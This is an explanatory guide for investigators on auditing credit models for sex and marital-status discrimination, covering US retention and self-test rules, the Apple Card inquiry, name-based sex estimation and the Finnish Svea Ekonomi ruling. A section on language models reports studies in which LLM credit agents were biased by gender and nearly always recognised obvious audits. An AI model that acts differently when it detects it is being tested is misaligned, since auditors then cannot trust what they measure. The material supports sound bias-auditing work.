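A bank has probably already tested its model for discrimination. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors, and everyone who worked at a lender covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for compliance. Many said their firms rated each model's risk and tested high-risk models more thoroughly. Staff also checked the inputs for variables that obviously stand in for protected traits, but methods varied widely between firms. An investigator should therefore ask how the lender rated the model and which tests it ran, because "we tested it" could mean a brief look at a list of inputs. The interviewees may come from unusually careful firms, since the researchers recruited people with experience of this work, partly through their own contacts.

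US law limits which of a lender's own checks for bias an investigator can demand. A "self-test" creates information that the lender could not get from its ordinary credit records, for example by sending people to pose as applicants. Its results are privileged, and the FDIC tells examiners not to ask for them unless the lender has chosen to disclose them. The privilege does not cover a "self-evaluation", which uses existing records such as past applications. An ordinary statistical comparison of approvals should count as a self-evaluation, so a lender that refuses to hand one over needs to explain what new information it created.

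Examiners may rely on a lender's self-evaluation in place of their own work only if it covers the same product, trait and stage of lending as their examination, and decisions from the past two years. They also compare a tenth of the cases, up to 50 from each group, with the underlying records.

### How long lenders must keep records

Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, a lender must keep a consumer's application, and any recorded information used to evaluate it, for at least 25 months after telling the applicant its decision. It must also keep the notice of the decision, any stated reasons for a refusal, and any written complaint of discrimination from the applicant. Once the lender has notice that an enforcement agency is investigating it for a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), it must keep the records until the case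 ends.

This leaves some gaps. Applicants have five years to sue under ECOA, so a lender may lawfully have destroyed most of the evidence by the time one sues. If a lender enters facts from a written application into a computer and decides automatically from those facts alone, it needs to keep only what it entered. It could then discard a woman's note explaining why she left work for three years. The rule also does not expressly mention old versions of a model. In the first letter, an investigator should therefore tell the lender that it is under investigation and ask it to preserve the model, its settings and its records of staff decisions.

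For an Apple Card decision made in August 2019, the 25-month record-retention period would have ended in September 2021. New York finished its investigation before then, but a regulator that first heard of the problem two years later would have had to rely on the records Goldman had chosen to keep.

### New York's investigation

Goldman first defended itself by saying that it didn't know applicants' sex or marital status when it assessed them. In the same statement, which MacRumors (2019) reported, it said that an outside firm had helped it review its credit decisions, and it offered to reconsider limits that customers thought too low. The claim not to know applicants' sex is plausible for an automatic decision but harder to accept when an employee handles the case. The manager who spoke to Jamie Heinemeier Hansson, for example, clearly knew her sex. When a lender makes this claim, the FDIC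 tells examiners to have it show that the staff who made the decision could not have found out the applicant's sex.

Within days of the complaints, Goldman re-examined the files of both couples and raised the two wives' limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped the six-month wait for reviews. The increases show that Goldman was willing to lend these women much more than its automatic process had offered. They don't prove that the original limits were discriminatory, since a bank facing bad publicity has other reasons to raise limits.

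The New York State Department of Financial Services reviewed several thousand pages of records and written answers from Goldman and Apple, met representatives of both companies, and interviewed witnesses and applicants who had complained. It also asked Goldman to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department of discrimination. Goldman identified the factors behind each decision, and the department found that the decisions appeared to follow the bank's credit policy and that none of the factors was unlawful.

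These explanations show that Goldman had a policy and seems to have followed it, which makes interference by individual employees less likely, but they don't show that the policy was fair to women. An investigator also can't tell from one woman's file whether the bank was more lenient with men who had the same weakness. The FDIC has examiners check this by looking for other applicants with the same weakness and seeing what happened to them.

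For a wider comparison, the department's specialists obtained data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the period between the card's launch and the first complaints. They used regression, a statistical method, to compare women's and men's results while adjusting for other differences between them. In March 2021 the department reported that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact.

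The department did find fault with how Goldman and Apple had treated their customers. Federal law requires a lender to explain a refusal but not a disappointing limit, so approved applicants had little idea why they received the limits they did, and the six-month wait left them unable to challenge those limits. The department partly blamed the rush to launch. The CFPB (2024) later reported that part of the pressure came from the companies' agreement, which set a target date of 1 March 2019 and encouraged an earlier launch by giving Apple a right to seek $25 million.

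During the investigation, Goldman and Apple published more about how they assess applicants. They also started a programme to help rejected applicants qualify later. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had joined and nearly 5,000 of them had received a card. In 2024, the CFPB ordered the two companies to pay over $89 million because of the Apple Card's marketing and customer service, not discrimination.

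### Why spouses who share money can get different limits

The Apple Card did not allow authorised users, so spouses who both wanted to use one had to apply separately. This put side by side two credit files that most couples would never have compared. Goldman said that many people with surprisingly low limits had mainly used supplementary cards on a spouse's account, which left them with little credit history of their own.

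Two spouses who always pay on time can also differ in how much of their available credit they use, one of the factors Goldman cited. Suppose a husband charges $2,000 a month to cards with a combined limit of $40,000, while his wife charges $1,000 to her only card, which has a $4,000 limit. They pay both bills in full from their joint account. When the bills arrive, he is using 5 percent of his available credit and she is using 25 percent. She could therefore look like the riskier borrower even though she spent half as much.

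The spouses' stated incomes may differ too. The application asked for "all sources of income", including income from someone else, such as a spouse. If the husband entered the household's income and the wife entered only her own, the model would have received different figures for the same household. An investigator should check what each spouse entered before attributing the difference in outcomes to the formula.

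None of this clearly explains the Heinemeier Hansson case. Jamie Heinemeier Hansson said she had a long credit history and a higher score, which does not fit well with the short-history explanation. However, there are several kinds of credit score, and Goldman may have used a different one from the one she saw. Someone with no debts may also have few accounts for a lender to judge. Neither Goldman nor the department published the two files or the reasons for the two limits, so outsiders cannot determine why the limits differed.

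The couple's comparison falls short of a good algorithm audit, a test that feeds a system known inputs and checks its outputs, although RAND called it a tidy example of one. A good audit would change only the applicant's sex, but these spouses, though they shared their assets, may have differed in most of what the model measured. RAND also wrote that comparing results across groups would likely have caught the bias, but nobody had published such a comparison at the time. The department later made one and reported no violation.

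The couples who tweeted were also not a random sample. People are more likely to post about a shocking difference than about two similar limits, and after the first tweets people were looking for women with low limits. When Jen Wieczner asked her husband to apply, he got a limit of $7,500 while hers was $20,000, although their credit scores were almost identical and neither carried any debt (Wieczner and Morris). Their case doesn't show that the model was fair either, because it could disadvantage women on average and still give some wives higher limits than their husbands.

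Comparing spouses is most informative when the investigator can see the inputs stored for each of them. If all the inputs match, the same version of the model should produce the same score. Different limits would then point to an input the lender had not disclosed, a separate rule or a decision by a member of staff. If the inputs differ, the differences explain this couple's limits, but the investigator still has to ask whether they disadvantage women in general.

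### How much the New York findings support

The New York State Department of Financial Services reviewed Goldman's records and found no policy of giving women lower limits and no sign that the bank deliberately judged them by a different standard, so those accusations are unlikely to be true. If the regression was sound, a large gap between similar women and men in New York is also unlikely.

The department's conclusion about disparate impact is harder to assess. David Heinemeier Hansson had told Bloomberg that he was not alleging an intent to discriminate but "a gender-discrimination outcome", according to the trade publication Banking Dive. Finding that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes does not fully address his claim, because the disadvantage may arise from those characteristics. A bank might, for example, give everyone with a short credit history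 a limit of $3,000 and everyone with a long one $12,000. If 50 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men have short histories, women's limits average $7,500 and men's $10,200, but a regression that adjusts for length of history would show no difference between them.

The department did not publish the unadjusted gap, though it may well have looked at it and judged it small or justified. It also did not say which characteristics it adjusted for, or whether "outcomes" meant approvals, limits, interest rates or all three, although the original complaint was about limits.

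The department also did not explain how it knew which applicants were women. Goldman said that it did not have this information when it assessed applicants, so the department may have estimated sex from first names or obtained it elsewhere. Mistakes in classifying applicants by sex usually make a real gap between men and women look smaller. The department reported no separate comparison of married and single applicants, so its findings provide little evidence about discrimination by marital status.

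The department probably had enough data to measure even a small gap precisely. If half of 400,000 applicants were women and the bank approved half of each group, chance alone would move the difference in approval rates by only about 0.3 percentage points either way. But the department published neither a coefficient, which would give the size of the adjusted gap, nor a margin of error, so a reader can't tell whether "similar" meant a difference of a tenth of a point or of three points.

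The couple whose complaint led to the investigation were probably not in the data. The regression covered only New York applicants, and the couple said they lived in a community property state, which New York is not. Goldman may have used the same model nationwide, in which case the results would be some evidence about other states, but the department did not address this.

The department could have filled most of these gaps in a page or two without identifying any customer or revealing Goldman's formula. It could have reported the number of women and men, how it determined gender, the factors it adjusted for, and the gap in approvals and credit limits before and after adjustment, with margins of error. Other regulators could then have copied the method, and outside researchers could have judged whether it could detect the discrimination the complainants suspected.

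## Finding out applicants' sex and marital status

An investigator has to know applicants' sex or marital status to compare how a credit model treats women and men, or married and single people. For most US loans other than mortgages, the lender doesn't have this information because Regulation B restricts what it may ask. Investigators usually estimate sex from first names, but errors in these estimates can make the gap between women and men look smaller or larger than it is. No similar method works for marital status.

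### What a US lender may ask

The CFPB's *Rules concerning requests for information* prohibit lenders from asking about anyone's sex in connection with a loan, with a few exceptions. One exception allows the application form to ask for a title, such as Ms., Miss, Mr. or Mrs., if the question is marked as optional. An investigator should ask for any titles on file, though applicants who skipped the question may differ from those who answered it.

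Whether a lender may ask about marital status depends on the type of credit. When someone applies alone for a credit card or other unsecured loan, the lender may not ask whether she is married unless she lives in a community property state or is relying on property in one to repay. For joint or secured credit, the lender may ask, but only using the categories married, unmarried and separated. A card issuer might therefore know the marital status of its applicants in California, a community property state, but not of those in New York. "Unmarried" includes single, divorced and widowed people, so regulators can't tell from even complete answers whether a lender treats divorced women worse than women who never married.

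These limits make it harder for staff to discriminate, but they also make discrimination harder to detect. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did not change them in its 2026 rule.

A lender may collect otherwise restricted information, including marital status, if a court or enforcement agency requires it by order or agreement to monitor or enforce compliance. State attorneys general can also require this. A regulator could therefore have the lender write to a sample of past applicants and ask for their sex and their marital status when they applied. Applicants whom the lender refused may be less likely to reply, but even a thousand answers would show roughly how often name-based estimates are wrong.

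### Asking about sex for a self-test

A lender may also ask about sex, but not marital status, as part of a self-test. It must tell applicants that answering is optional, that it is collecting the information to check its compliance with ECOA, and that the law forbids it from discriminating based on their answer or refusal to answer.

A lender that has run a self-test may hold the data an investigator wants, but the privilege for self-tests covers the data as well as the conclusions. The investigator may still ask whether the lender ran a self-test, how it did so and what period the test covered. According to the CFPB's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, a lender whose self-test shows a likely violation keeps the privilege only if it takes appropriate corrective action. The privilege also doesn't apply in a case brought solely under a state's fair lending law.

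Data that an agency orders a lender to collect are not privileged, because the collection is not voluntary. An investigator who needs to know applicants' sex may therefore do better to order a new survey than to dispute whether an old self-test is privileged.

### What mortgage records contain

The CFPB's *Information for monitoring purposes* requires mortgage lenders to ask for an applicant's sex, marital status, age, race and ethnicity when the loan is for buying or refinancing the applicant's main home. The applicant may decline to answer. The lender must then record her sex, as far as possible, from her appearance or surname, but it doesn't have to guess her marital status. Lenders can't see people who apply online without video, and a surname is little help in determining sex, so this information may be missing more often for online applicants, who could differ from others in age or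 income.

The requirement also doesn't cover loans for home improvement or debt consolidation, even when the home secures them, or most home equity lines of credit. Lenders sometimes make mistakes in collecting the data. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Government Monitoring Information Requirements Under the HMDA and the ECOA* describes violations that Federal Reserve examiners commonly found. An investigator should count the applications with missing data before calculating approval rates.

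Many mortgage lenders also report each application to the government under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). The reports include the applicant's sex and income, the loan amount and the outcome, and show whether the lender recorded sex by observation. They do not include marital status, which an investigator must get from the lender's own files. The public version also leaves out names and credit scores, so an outsider can find a gap in outcomes between women and men but can't tell how much of it credit scores would explain.

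### Estimating sex from a first name

For a credit card or car loan, the usual substitute is a name-based estimate. The CFPB's *Preventing illegal discrimination in auto lending* describes the method. The Social Security Administration publishes the number of girls and boys given each first name in each birth year, leaving out names given to fewer than five children of that sex. The investigator looks up the applicant's first name, preferably for her year of birth, and calculates the share of its holders who are female:

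$$p = \frac{\text{girls with the name}}{\text{girls with the name} + \text{boys with the name}}$$

If an applicant was born in 1985, and 900 girls and 100 boys born that year received the applicant's name, the estimated probability that the applicant is a woman is 0.9. The birth year matters because a name given mostly to one sex can later be given mostly to the other. Ashley and Leslie were mostly men's names in the early twentieth century and later became mostly women's.

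The investigator can turn this probability into a hard label by calling everyone above 0.5 a woman and everyone else a man. A stricter version labels only people above 0.9 or below 0.1, say, and drops the rest. Alternatively, the investigator can use the probability as a weight, so that an applicant with a probability of 0.9 counts as nine-tenths of a woman and one-tenth of a man. The approval rate for women is then

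$$\frac{\sum p_i a_i}{\sum p_i}$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if the lender approved applicant $i$ and 0 if it refused. For men, $1 - p_i$ replaces $p_i$. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, used weights for their audit of an online lender and got similar results when they switched to hard labels.

Estimating race takes more steps than estimating sex. The CFPB's *proxy methodology* estimates the probability of each race from the applicant's surname, then adjusts it using the racial makeup of her neighbourhood. Neighbourhood is little help in estimating sex, since women and men mostly live in the same places.

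A first name can be better evidence of disparate treatment than of disparate impact. The FDIC lets examiners use a first name as a "surrogate" for gender when they choose loan files to compare. For surnames, it reasons that examiners can assume the lender drew the same conclusion they did, unless the lender shows otherwise. If an underwriter mistook a man named Leslie for a woman and treated him worse for it, his name would explain the treatment even though he is a man. A test for disparate impact needs the applicant's actual sex, so relying on his name would put him in the wrong group.

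The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency tells its examiners to consult its statisticians, lawyers and policy staff before using such estimates.

### How often the estimates are wrong

The CFPB described the method without giving an error rate. In *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* (2018), Santamaría and Mihaljević tested five services, which use larger and more international name lists, on 7,076 names of people whose gender they knew. The best service misclassified or failed to classify about 8 percent of the names. The test names came largely from scientific authors around the world, so names in a typical pool of US applicants are probably easier to classify.

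Some names cause more errors than others. Unisex names produce probabilities near 0.5, so the investigator can see that the guess is uncertain. Immigrants' names can produce a probability that looks certain but points to the wrong sex. The Social Security counts come from births in the United States, where Andrea is almost always a woman's name, but in Italy it is usually a man's. Other names are missing from the counts, and the services in the 2018 comparison did worst on Asian names. If the investigator drops everyone whose name isn't on the list, the test may reveal little about how the lender treats immigrant women.

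The method also can't identify non-binary applicants, because the birth records contain only two categories. New York's credit discrimination law covers gender identity, but a regulator can't use first names to test for that kind of discrimination. It would have to rely on what applicants say about themselves.

A bank that also makes mortgages has the names and recorded sex of its mortgage applicants, so it can estimate their sex from their names and count how often the estimate is wrong. This error rate may understate the errors for its credit card applicants if a larger share of them are recent immigrants.

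### What errors do to a measured gap

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the lender approves 60 percent of the men and 50 percent of the women. The name-based estimates put 5 percent of each group, chosen at random, in the wrong one. The people labelled as men are now 950 men and 50 women, and those labelled as women are 950 women and 50 men. Their approval rates are

$$0.95 \times 60 + 0.05 \times 50 = 59.5 \text{ percent}$$

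$$0.95 \times 50 + 0.05 \times 60 = 50.5 \text{ percent}$$

The measured gap is 9 points, but the true gap is 10. An investigator who knows the error rate $e$ can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by $1 - 2e$, which is 0.9 here.

This correction assumes that the groups are the same size and have the same error rate, and that errors are unrelated to approval. If 80 percent of applicants are men, the same 5 percent error rate puts 40 men among every 230 people labelled as women, and the measured gap falls to about 8.1 points.

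Weights do not solve the problem. Suppose half the applicants have names whose holders are 95 percent women, and the other half names whose holders are 95 percent men. Hard labels again give a gap of 9 points, but weights give only 8.1, because every applicant with a typical man's name also counts slightly towards the women's average. A better method measures how approval changes with the probability itself. Moving from typical men's names to typical women's names raises the share of women by 90 percentage points and lowers approval by 9 points, so moving from all men to all women should lower it by 10. This works only if a name has no connection with approval except through sex.

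That assumption is doubtful for immigrants, who may have both unfamiliar names and short credit histories. When errors are related to approval, the measured gap in two equal groups with the same error rate is

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} - 2e(m - w)$$

where $m$ and $w$ are the approval rates of the mislabelled men and the mislabelled women. Suppose the mislabelled men are mostly recent immigrants, of whom the lender approves 20 percent, while it approves 50 percent of the mislabelled women. The measured gap is then 13 points instead of 10.

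| Approval of mislabelled men | Approval of mislabelled women | Measured gap (true gap: 10 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 9 |
| 20% | 50% | 13 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 100% | 20 |

Lenders have long objected to estimates of this kind. AFSA, a trade group for consumer lenders, argued that they tend to overstate disparities, citing research a consulting firm had prepared for it (AFSA 2018). The second row shows how this can happen, but random errors lead to understated disparities, so the objection isn't a good reason to dismiss every result based on names.

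The formula can also show whether labelling errors could plausibly explain a whole gap. With a 5 percent error rate, mislabelling could account for all of a measured 9-point gap only if the lender approved mislabelled women at a rate 90 points higher than mislabelled men, which is hard to believe. A measured 1-point gap would require a difference of only 10 points, so an investigator should give it little weight without better data.

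### Finding out who is married

First names can't be used to infer marital status in the same way. Parents choose them long before their children marry, so they carry almost no information about marriage beyond what they suggest about age. A changed surname is a better clue, and lenders may ask for other names under which an applicant has had credit. But a search for changed surnames would miss the many women who keep their names when they marry and nearly all married men, and it would wrongly count some divorced women who still use a married name.

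Investigators might instead predict marriage from age, income and address. These facts also affect credit decisions, directly or through the applicant's credit history, so errors in the predictions would probably be related to approval. Older applicants are more likely to be married and tend to have longer credit histories. A model that rewards long histories could appear to favour married people even if it treated married and single people of the same age alike.

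That leaves whatever the lender's files happen to reveal. Even when a lender may not ask about marital status directly, it may ask questions that disclose it:

| Record | What it may reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Mrs." suggests that the applicant is or was married | Optional, and says nothing about men |
| Source of income | Reliance on a spouse's pay | Misses couples in which each applicant relies on their own income |
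| Alimony or child support | A former spouse or partner | The applicant need not disclose such income unless she wants the lender to count it |
| Joint application or shared debt | A possible spouse | The other person may be a parent, sibling or friend |
| Property deed | Some deeds describe the owners as a married couple | Covers only owners, and may predate a divorce |

The number of an applicant's dependants, which a lender may also ask about, is a poor guide because single people have children too.

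These records can identify some married applicants, but a blank doesn't mean someone is single. Comparing people known to be married with everybody else would put many married people in the wrong group, which usually makes a gap look smaller. The married applicants who can be identified may also not be typical. Someone who relies on a spouse's income probably earns less than other married applicants, so a low credit limit might reflect their earnings rather than their marriage.

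Missing data on marital status matters less for an individual complaint, since the applicant can say whether she was married and the investigator can check what the lender knew. For comparing groups of credit card applicants, the best source is probably a survey ordered by an agency, or the lender's records from community property states. Either source should record marital status on the date of the application, because someone who was single then may have married since.

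### What European data protection law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or marital status. A lender may therefore record an applicant's sex and marital status without meeting the stricter conditions for special categories. It still needs a lawful basis, such as a legal duty or a legitimate interest that the applicant's interests do not outweigh. It must also have a specific purpose and collect only what that purpose requires.

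The EU's Court of Justice applied these limits strictly in January 2025, in a case about a French rail company that made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" when they bought tickets. The court held that the company did not need this information to carry out the contract, particularly if it only wanted to personalise its messages. A lender that asks about sex to test its model for discrimination has a stronger reason, but it should still keep the answers away from the staff and systems that make credit decisions, and delete them when it no longer needs them.

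Lenders in Finland and Sweden that lawfully hold an applicant's national identity number can work out the applicant's recorded sex without asking, because one digit is odd for men and even for women. This is far more reliable than inferring it from a first name.

Marital status data needs more care when it includes a partner's name. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's spouse or partner could indirectly reveal sexual orientation, so the stricter rules for sensitive data applied. Recording only "married" or "single" reveals much less.

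A supervisor can rely on a different lawful basis, the performance of a public task, if EU or national law gives it the power to investigate. It may then demand records of sex or marital status that the lender already holds. The GDPR does not require anyone to gather data for discrimination tests, so whether a supervisor can make a lender start collecting these records depends on its powers under that EU or national law. The UK's version of the GDPR treats sex and marital status the same way.

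## Testing for disparate treatment

Evidence of disparate treatment ranges from a line of code that mentions sex to a pattern in how underwriters handle borderline cases. It makes sense to start with the code and written policies, because a formula that explicitly gives women fewer points is hard to dispute. Later tests take more work, and a lender that treated applicants unfairly can still pass some of them.

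### Searching policies, code and training data

The FDIC and other bank supervisors use interagency procedures to examine lenders. If examiners find a policy or scorecard that openly uses a prohibited basis, they record its exact wording, its stated purpose, who approved it, when it took effect, how widely the lender applied it and whom it harmed. Remarks by staff can also be overt evidence. The FDIC gives the example of a lender that refuses a loan because "a single woman could not maintain a large house", which is an apparent violation, unlike a note that merely describes the applicant as a woman. If an employee speaks badly of women without connecting this to credit, examiners check that employee's decisions.

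Written policies may be out of date, so the investigator should compare them with the code and with the inputs logged for real applications. Sex may enter the model through another field, such as the applicant's title or a digit of a national identity number. It may also determine which formula the lender uses. Some lenders have a separate scorecard for applicants below a cutoff age, which is set between 25 and 30. A lender could split its scorecards by marital status in the same way, without listing marital status as an input in either one. The investigator should also check the rules that turn a score into a credit limit.

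When examining the training data, investigators mainly need to check what the model learned to predict. A model trained on whether past customers repaid at least targets credit risk, but one trained to imitate underwriters' past approvals may reproduce their prejudices, even if it was never given the applicants' sex. A column for sex in the training data does not prove a violation, since the developers may have used it only to test for bias. The investigator needs to find out whether it affected the model's weights.

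A lender that buys credit scores from an outside supplier may not know what is in them, so an investigator should put the same questions to the supplier. In February 2026 Estonia's Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner published *Soo kui demograafilise tunnuse kasutamise lubatavus krediidiriski hindamisel*, an opinion on whether the law allows sex as an input in credit scoring. Someone who had worked on a scoring company's model had complained that it gave women higher scores. The company confirmed that some of its models, which use logistic regression, included sex and age, but argued that these inputs made predictions more accurate and that lenders, not the company, made the credit decisions. The commissioner replied that the scores still affected people's access to credit, and that Estonian law does not allow lenders to distinguish by sex when assessing creditworthiness.

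### The Svea Ekonomi decision

In a Finnish case against Svea Ekonomi, a tribunal dealt with a credit score based largely on traits of this kind. In July 2015 the company refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties from a thinly populated area who was trying to buy building materials online. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first told him it did not have to give a reason, then said it had relied on a statistical score. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year and took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal.

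The man had no payment defaults in the company's records or in the credit register, and the company had not asked about his income. His score therefore depended on his sex, age, first language and place of residence. For each group, the system calculated the share of people with bad credit records and awarded points accordingly. Being either a woman or a Swedish speaker would have earned him enough extra points to get the loan. (Accounts differ on whether the scoring system was the company's own or a supplier's.)

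Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, quote the tribunal's reasoning at length. The tribunal accepted that checking creditworthiness is a legitimate aim, but said that this means assessing "an individual's credit behaviour, credit history, income level and assets". The company should have looked at facts such as the man's income, debts and employment. The tribunal then considered the four traits separately:

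| Trait | The tribunal's view |
|---|---|
| Sex | Not a legitimate input, because EU law prohibits its use as an actuarial factor in financial services |
| First language | Not legitimate, because it separates people along ethnic lines in practice |
| Place of residence | Not legitimate, because the company had not shown that living in an area says anything about one resident's ability to repay |
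| Age | Not legitimate here, though it might be when assessing young people |

The tribunal also objected to a decision based solely on how other people had behaved. Svea Ekonomi's score used almost nothing about the man's own finances, whereas most credit models use the applicant's debts and payment record. Taken literally, the objection could also cover those models, because all credit models are built from data on earlier borrowers.

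The decision, number 216/2017, is dated 21 March 2018, according to the European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. The tribunal found direct discrimination on multiple grounds and prohibited the company from continuing the practice. It also set a conditional fine of €100,000, payable only if the company did not comply within six months, according to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021).

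The company's country manager told the Finnish news service MTV Uutiset that it based its decisions on an overall assessment of each individual, which is hard to reconcile with its failure to ask about income. The manager also said that similar scoring was very common in the industry, which was probably true. The company said it would appeal but did not, so the decision became final. In a separate case, the Data Protection Ombudsman ordered the company to explain to the complainant how its automated decisions worked.

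Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA (2024), reported that some consumer lenders still used gender or native language to assess credit risk. FIN-FSA's *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers’ creditworthiness* (2026) found that some lenders had never checked whether their scoring criteria complied with discrimination law.

### Rescoring applications with only the sex changed

If sex is an input to the model, an investigator can measure its effect directly. The investigator scores each stored application twice, once as a woman's and once as a man's, keeps all other inputs the same, and counts how many decisions change.

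Suppose a logistic regression adds 0.3 to the weighted sum for men, and the lender refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 5 percent. Adding 0.3 multiplies the odds of default by $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35. If the model gives a woman a 4.2 percent chance of default, it gives an otherwise identical man a 5.6 percent chance, so the lender approves her and refuses him. If her chance is 2 percent, his is 2.7 percent, and the lender approves both. The penalty applies to every man, but it changes the decision only for those near the cut-off. An investigator should therefore report how far the scores move as well as how many decisions change, especially if the score also sets interest rates.

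If sex is not an input, changing the applicant's sex and rescoring the application produces the same score, because the model receives the same data both times. This is true even if managers chose the inputs to exclude women. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has taken parental leave in the past five years. Changing "woman" to "man" on a mother's application leaves the parental leave in place, so the lender still refuses her. A lender that reports no change in 100,000 rescored applications has shown only that its model doesn't use sex directly, which a list of inputs would have shown with less work.

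Running a few altered applications through the lender's whole process is still worthwhile, because a fraud check or a supplier's score may use a title or first name that the main model ignores. Some researchers would also change inputs that sex may have influenced, such as job history, but the investigator would then have to guess what job history a woman would have had as a man, and could not check that guess against any record.

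### Language models that read loan files

Trait-change tests are more useful when a lender uses a language model to read applications, because a first name, the phrase "my husband" or a letter about maternity leave can affect the model's answer even if the form doesn't ask for the applicant's sex.

*MASCA* (2025) describes a credit-assessment system made up of several language-model agents and a test of it on 115 applications. The system decided 65.22 percent of the applications (75) correctly when they described the applicant as male, and 58.26 percent (67) when the researchers changed only the gender to female. The decision changed in 14 cases, so if every decision was a simple yes or no, 11 went from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right. This is fairly good evidence that gender affected the decisions, but it doesn't show how many women lost a loan, because a correct decision can be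 a refusal. The system also gave lower confidence scores to the female applicants it approved.

When the researchers removed gender altogether, accuracy fell further, to 51.30 percent. They took this as a sign of indirect bias from features that correlate with gender. They may be right, but accuracy could also have fallen equally for women and men. The system may simply be sensitive to the file's wording.

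*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more tightly controlled design. In one prompt, a model is asked to rate an application for a $10,000 unsecured loan over 36 months, from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely approve). The applicant always earns $50,000, pays $500 a month on existing debts, has a credit score of 680 and has held the same job for three years. The prompt varies gender, race, age, citizenship and education, with two options for each, which gives 32 possible applicants. Comparing their ratings can show whether gender matters more for some groups than others. White men without degrees got the lowest ratings, so it is unsafe to assume that any bias will run against women. However, real applications rarely describe the applicant as "a young White man", and a model may react differently to a first name.

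The result of such a test may change with its wording or layout. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. They were studying race, but their findings about method apply to gender too. The models nearly always recognised when an obvious audit was testing them. When shown two otherwise identical applications side by side, they declared a tie every time, whether the applications differed in race or in a hobby. When ranking candidates, they favoured those listed first, and this effect was as large as any demographic effect in the study.

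An investigator should separately submit two versions of an application that differ only in the trait being tested, using real files where possible because short artificial prompts can make the trait too prominent. The baseline experiment in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), for example, gave the model little more than an applicant's credit score and race. In a longer file, the investigator has to change every mention of the trait and nothing else. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses a language model for this, with instructions to make the smallest edits needed and add no explanation. Someone should still check the edits, because a model asked to change a husband to a wife might also change that person's job.

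The investigator also needs to run unaltered files more than once, since language models can give different answers to the same text. If a system changed its decision on 8 percent of files when they were simply rerun, about 9 changes in 115 would be noise, and a total of 14 would be much weaker evidence of bias.

Neither gender experiment varied marital status. An investigator could test its effect the same way, for example by replacing "my husband and I rent" with "my flatmate and I rent" while keeping the rent and incomes the same.

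### Stand-in variables

A credit model's inputs may be enough to infer an applicant's sex even when sex is not one of them. To measure how well they predict it, the investigator builds a second model that uses the same inputs to predict whether each applicant is a woman. The investigator fits this second model on some of the applicants and tests it on the rest, because a complex model can memorise the applicants it was fitted on.

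A common measure of success is the AUC, which here is the chance that the second model gives a randomly chosen woman a higher probability of being a woman than it gives a randomly chosen man. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The test should use all the inputs together, because inputs that each predict sex weakly can predict it well in combination. Removing them one at a time then shows which ones matter most, although removing one of two inputs that carry the same information may barely change the AUC. If the investigator had to estimate sex from first names, errors in those estimates will usually make the AUC too low.

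A high AUC alone is weak evidence of the lender's motives. Income, occupation and length of employment all differ between women and men, so an ordinary set of financial inputs may well predict sex with an AUC of 0.7 or more. As Sargeant and Magnusson point out, nearly every input may contain some information about protected traits. They contrast income and debts, which affect ability to repay, with hair length, which often indicates gender but has no plausible effect on repayment. An investigator would want to know why a lender used an input like hair length.

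Most inputs are less obviously linked to sex than hair length, but a further test can help. Suppose that 5 percent of men and 3 percent of women default. A model gives extra points for holding a clothing chain's store card, which 80 percent of women and 20 percent of men have. Within each sex, cardholders default as often as those without the card.

| | Cardholders | Default rate | Others | Default rate |
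|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 women | 800 | 3% | 200 | 3% |
| 1,000 men | 200 | 5% | 800 | 5% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 3.4% | 1,000 | 4.6% |

A model that can't see sex will find that cardholders default less often, by 1.2 percentage points, and reward them for it. The investigator can refit a copy of the model with sex included, for testing only. The card then has no effect, so all of its predictive power came from its link with sex. In a simple linear model, the relationship is

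$$\text{apparent effect} = \text{own effect} + \text{effect of sex} \times \text{difference in the share of women}$$

In this example, holding the card has no effect of its own on default, being a woman lowers the default rate by 2 percentage points, and the share of women is 60 percentage points higher among cardholders. Cardholders' default rate is therefore 1.2 points lower (−2 × 0.6 = −1.2). If short job tenure still predicted default after the investigator added sex to the model, the lender would have a better reason to use it.

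The store card helps women in the example because they default less often than men. Svea Ekonomi's system in Finland relied on the same pattern. Where women default less often, an input that serves only as a stand-in for sex will tend to favour them. An input that hurts women is more likely to reflect something else, such as shorter job histories, and may also predict default among men. The test is therefore more likely to support a man's complaint than a woman's, although default patterns differ between lenders and products.

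Since the 2026 rule, federal investigators have had to show intent. Even using the store card as an input doesn't prove it, because software may have selected the card without anyone noticing who held it. An investigator would look at who proposed the input, what the developers knew about it, and whether they kept it after a test showed that it added only information about sex. If managers insisted on keeping the input even though removing it didn't affect accuracy, their explanation would deserve close attention.

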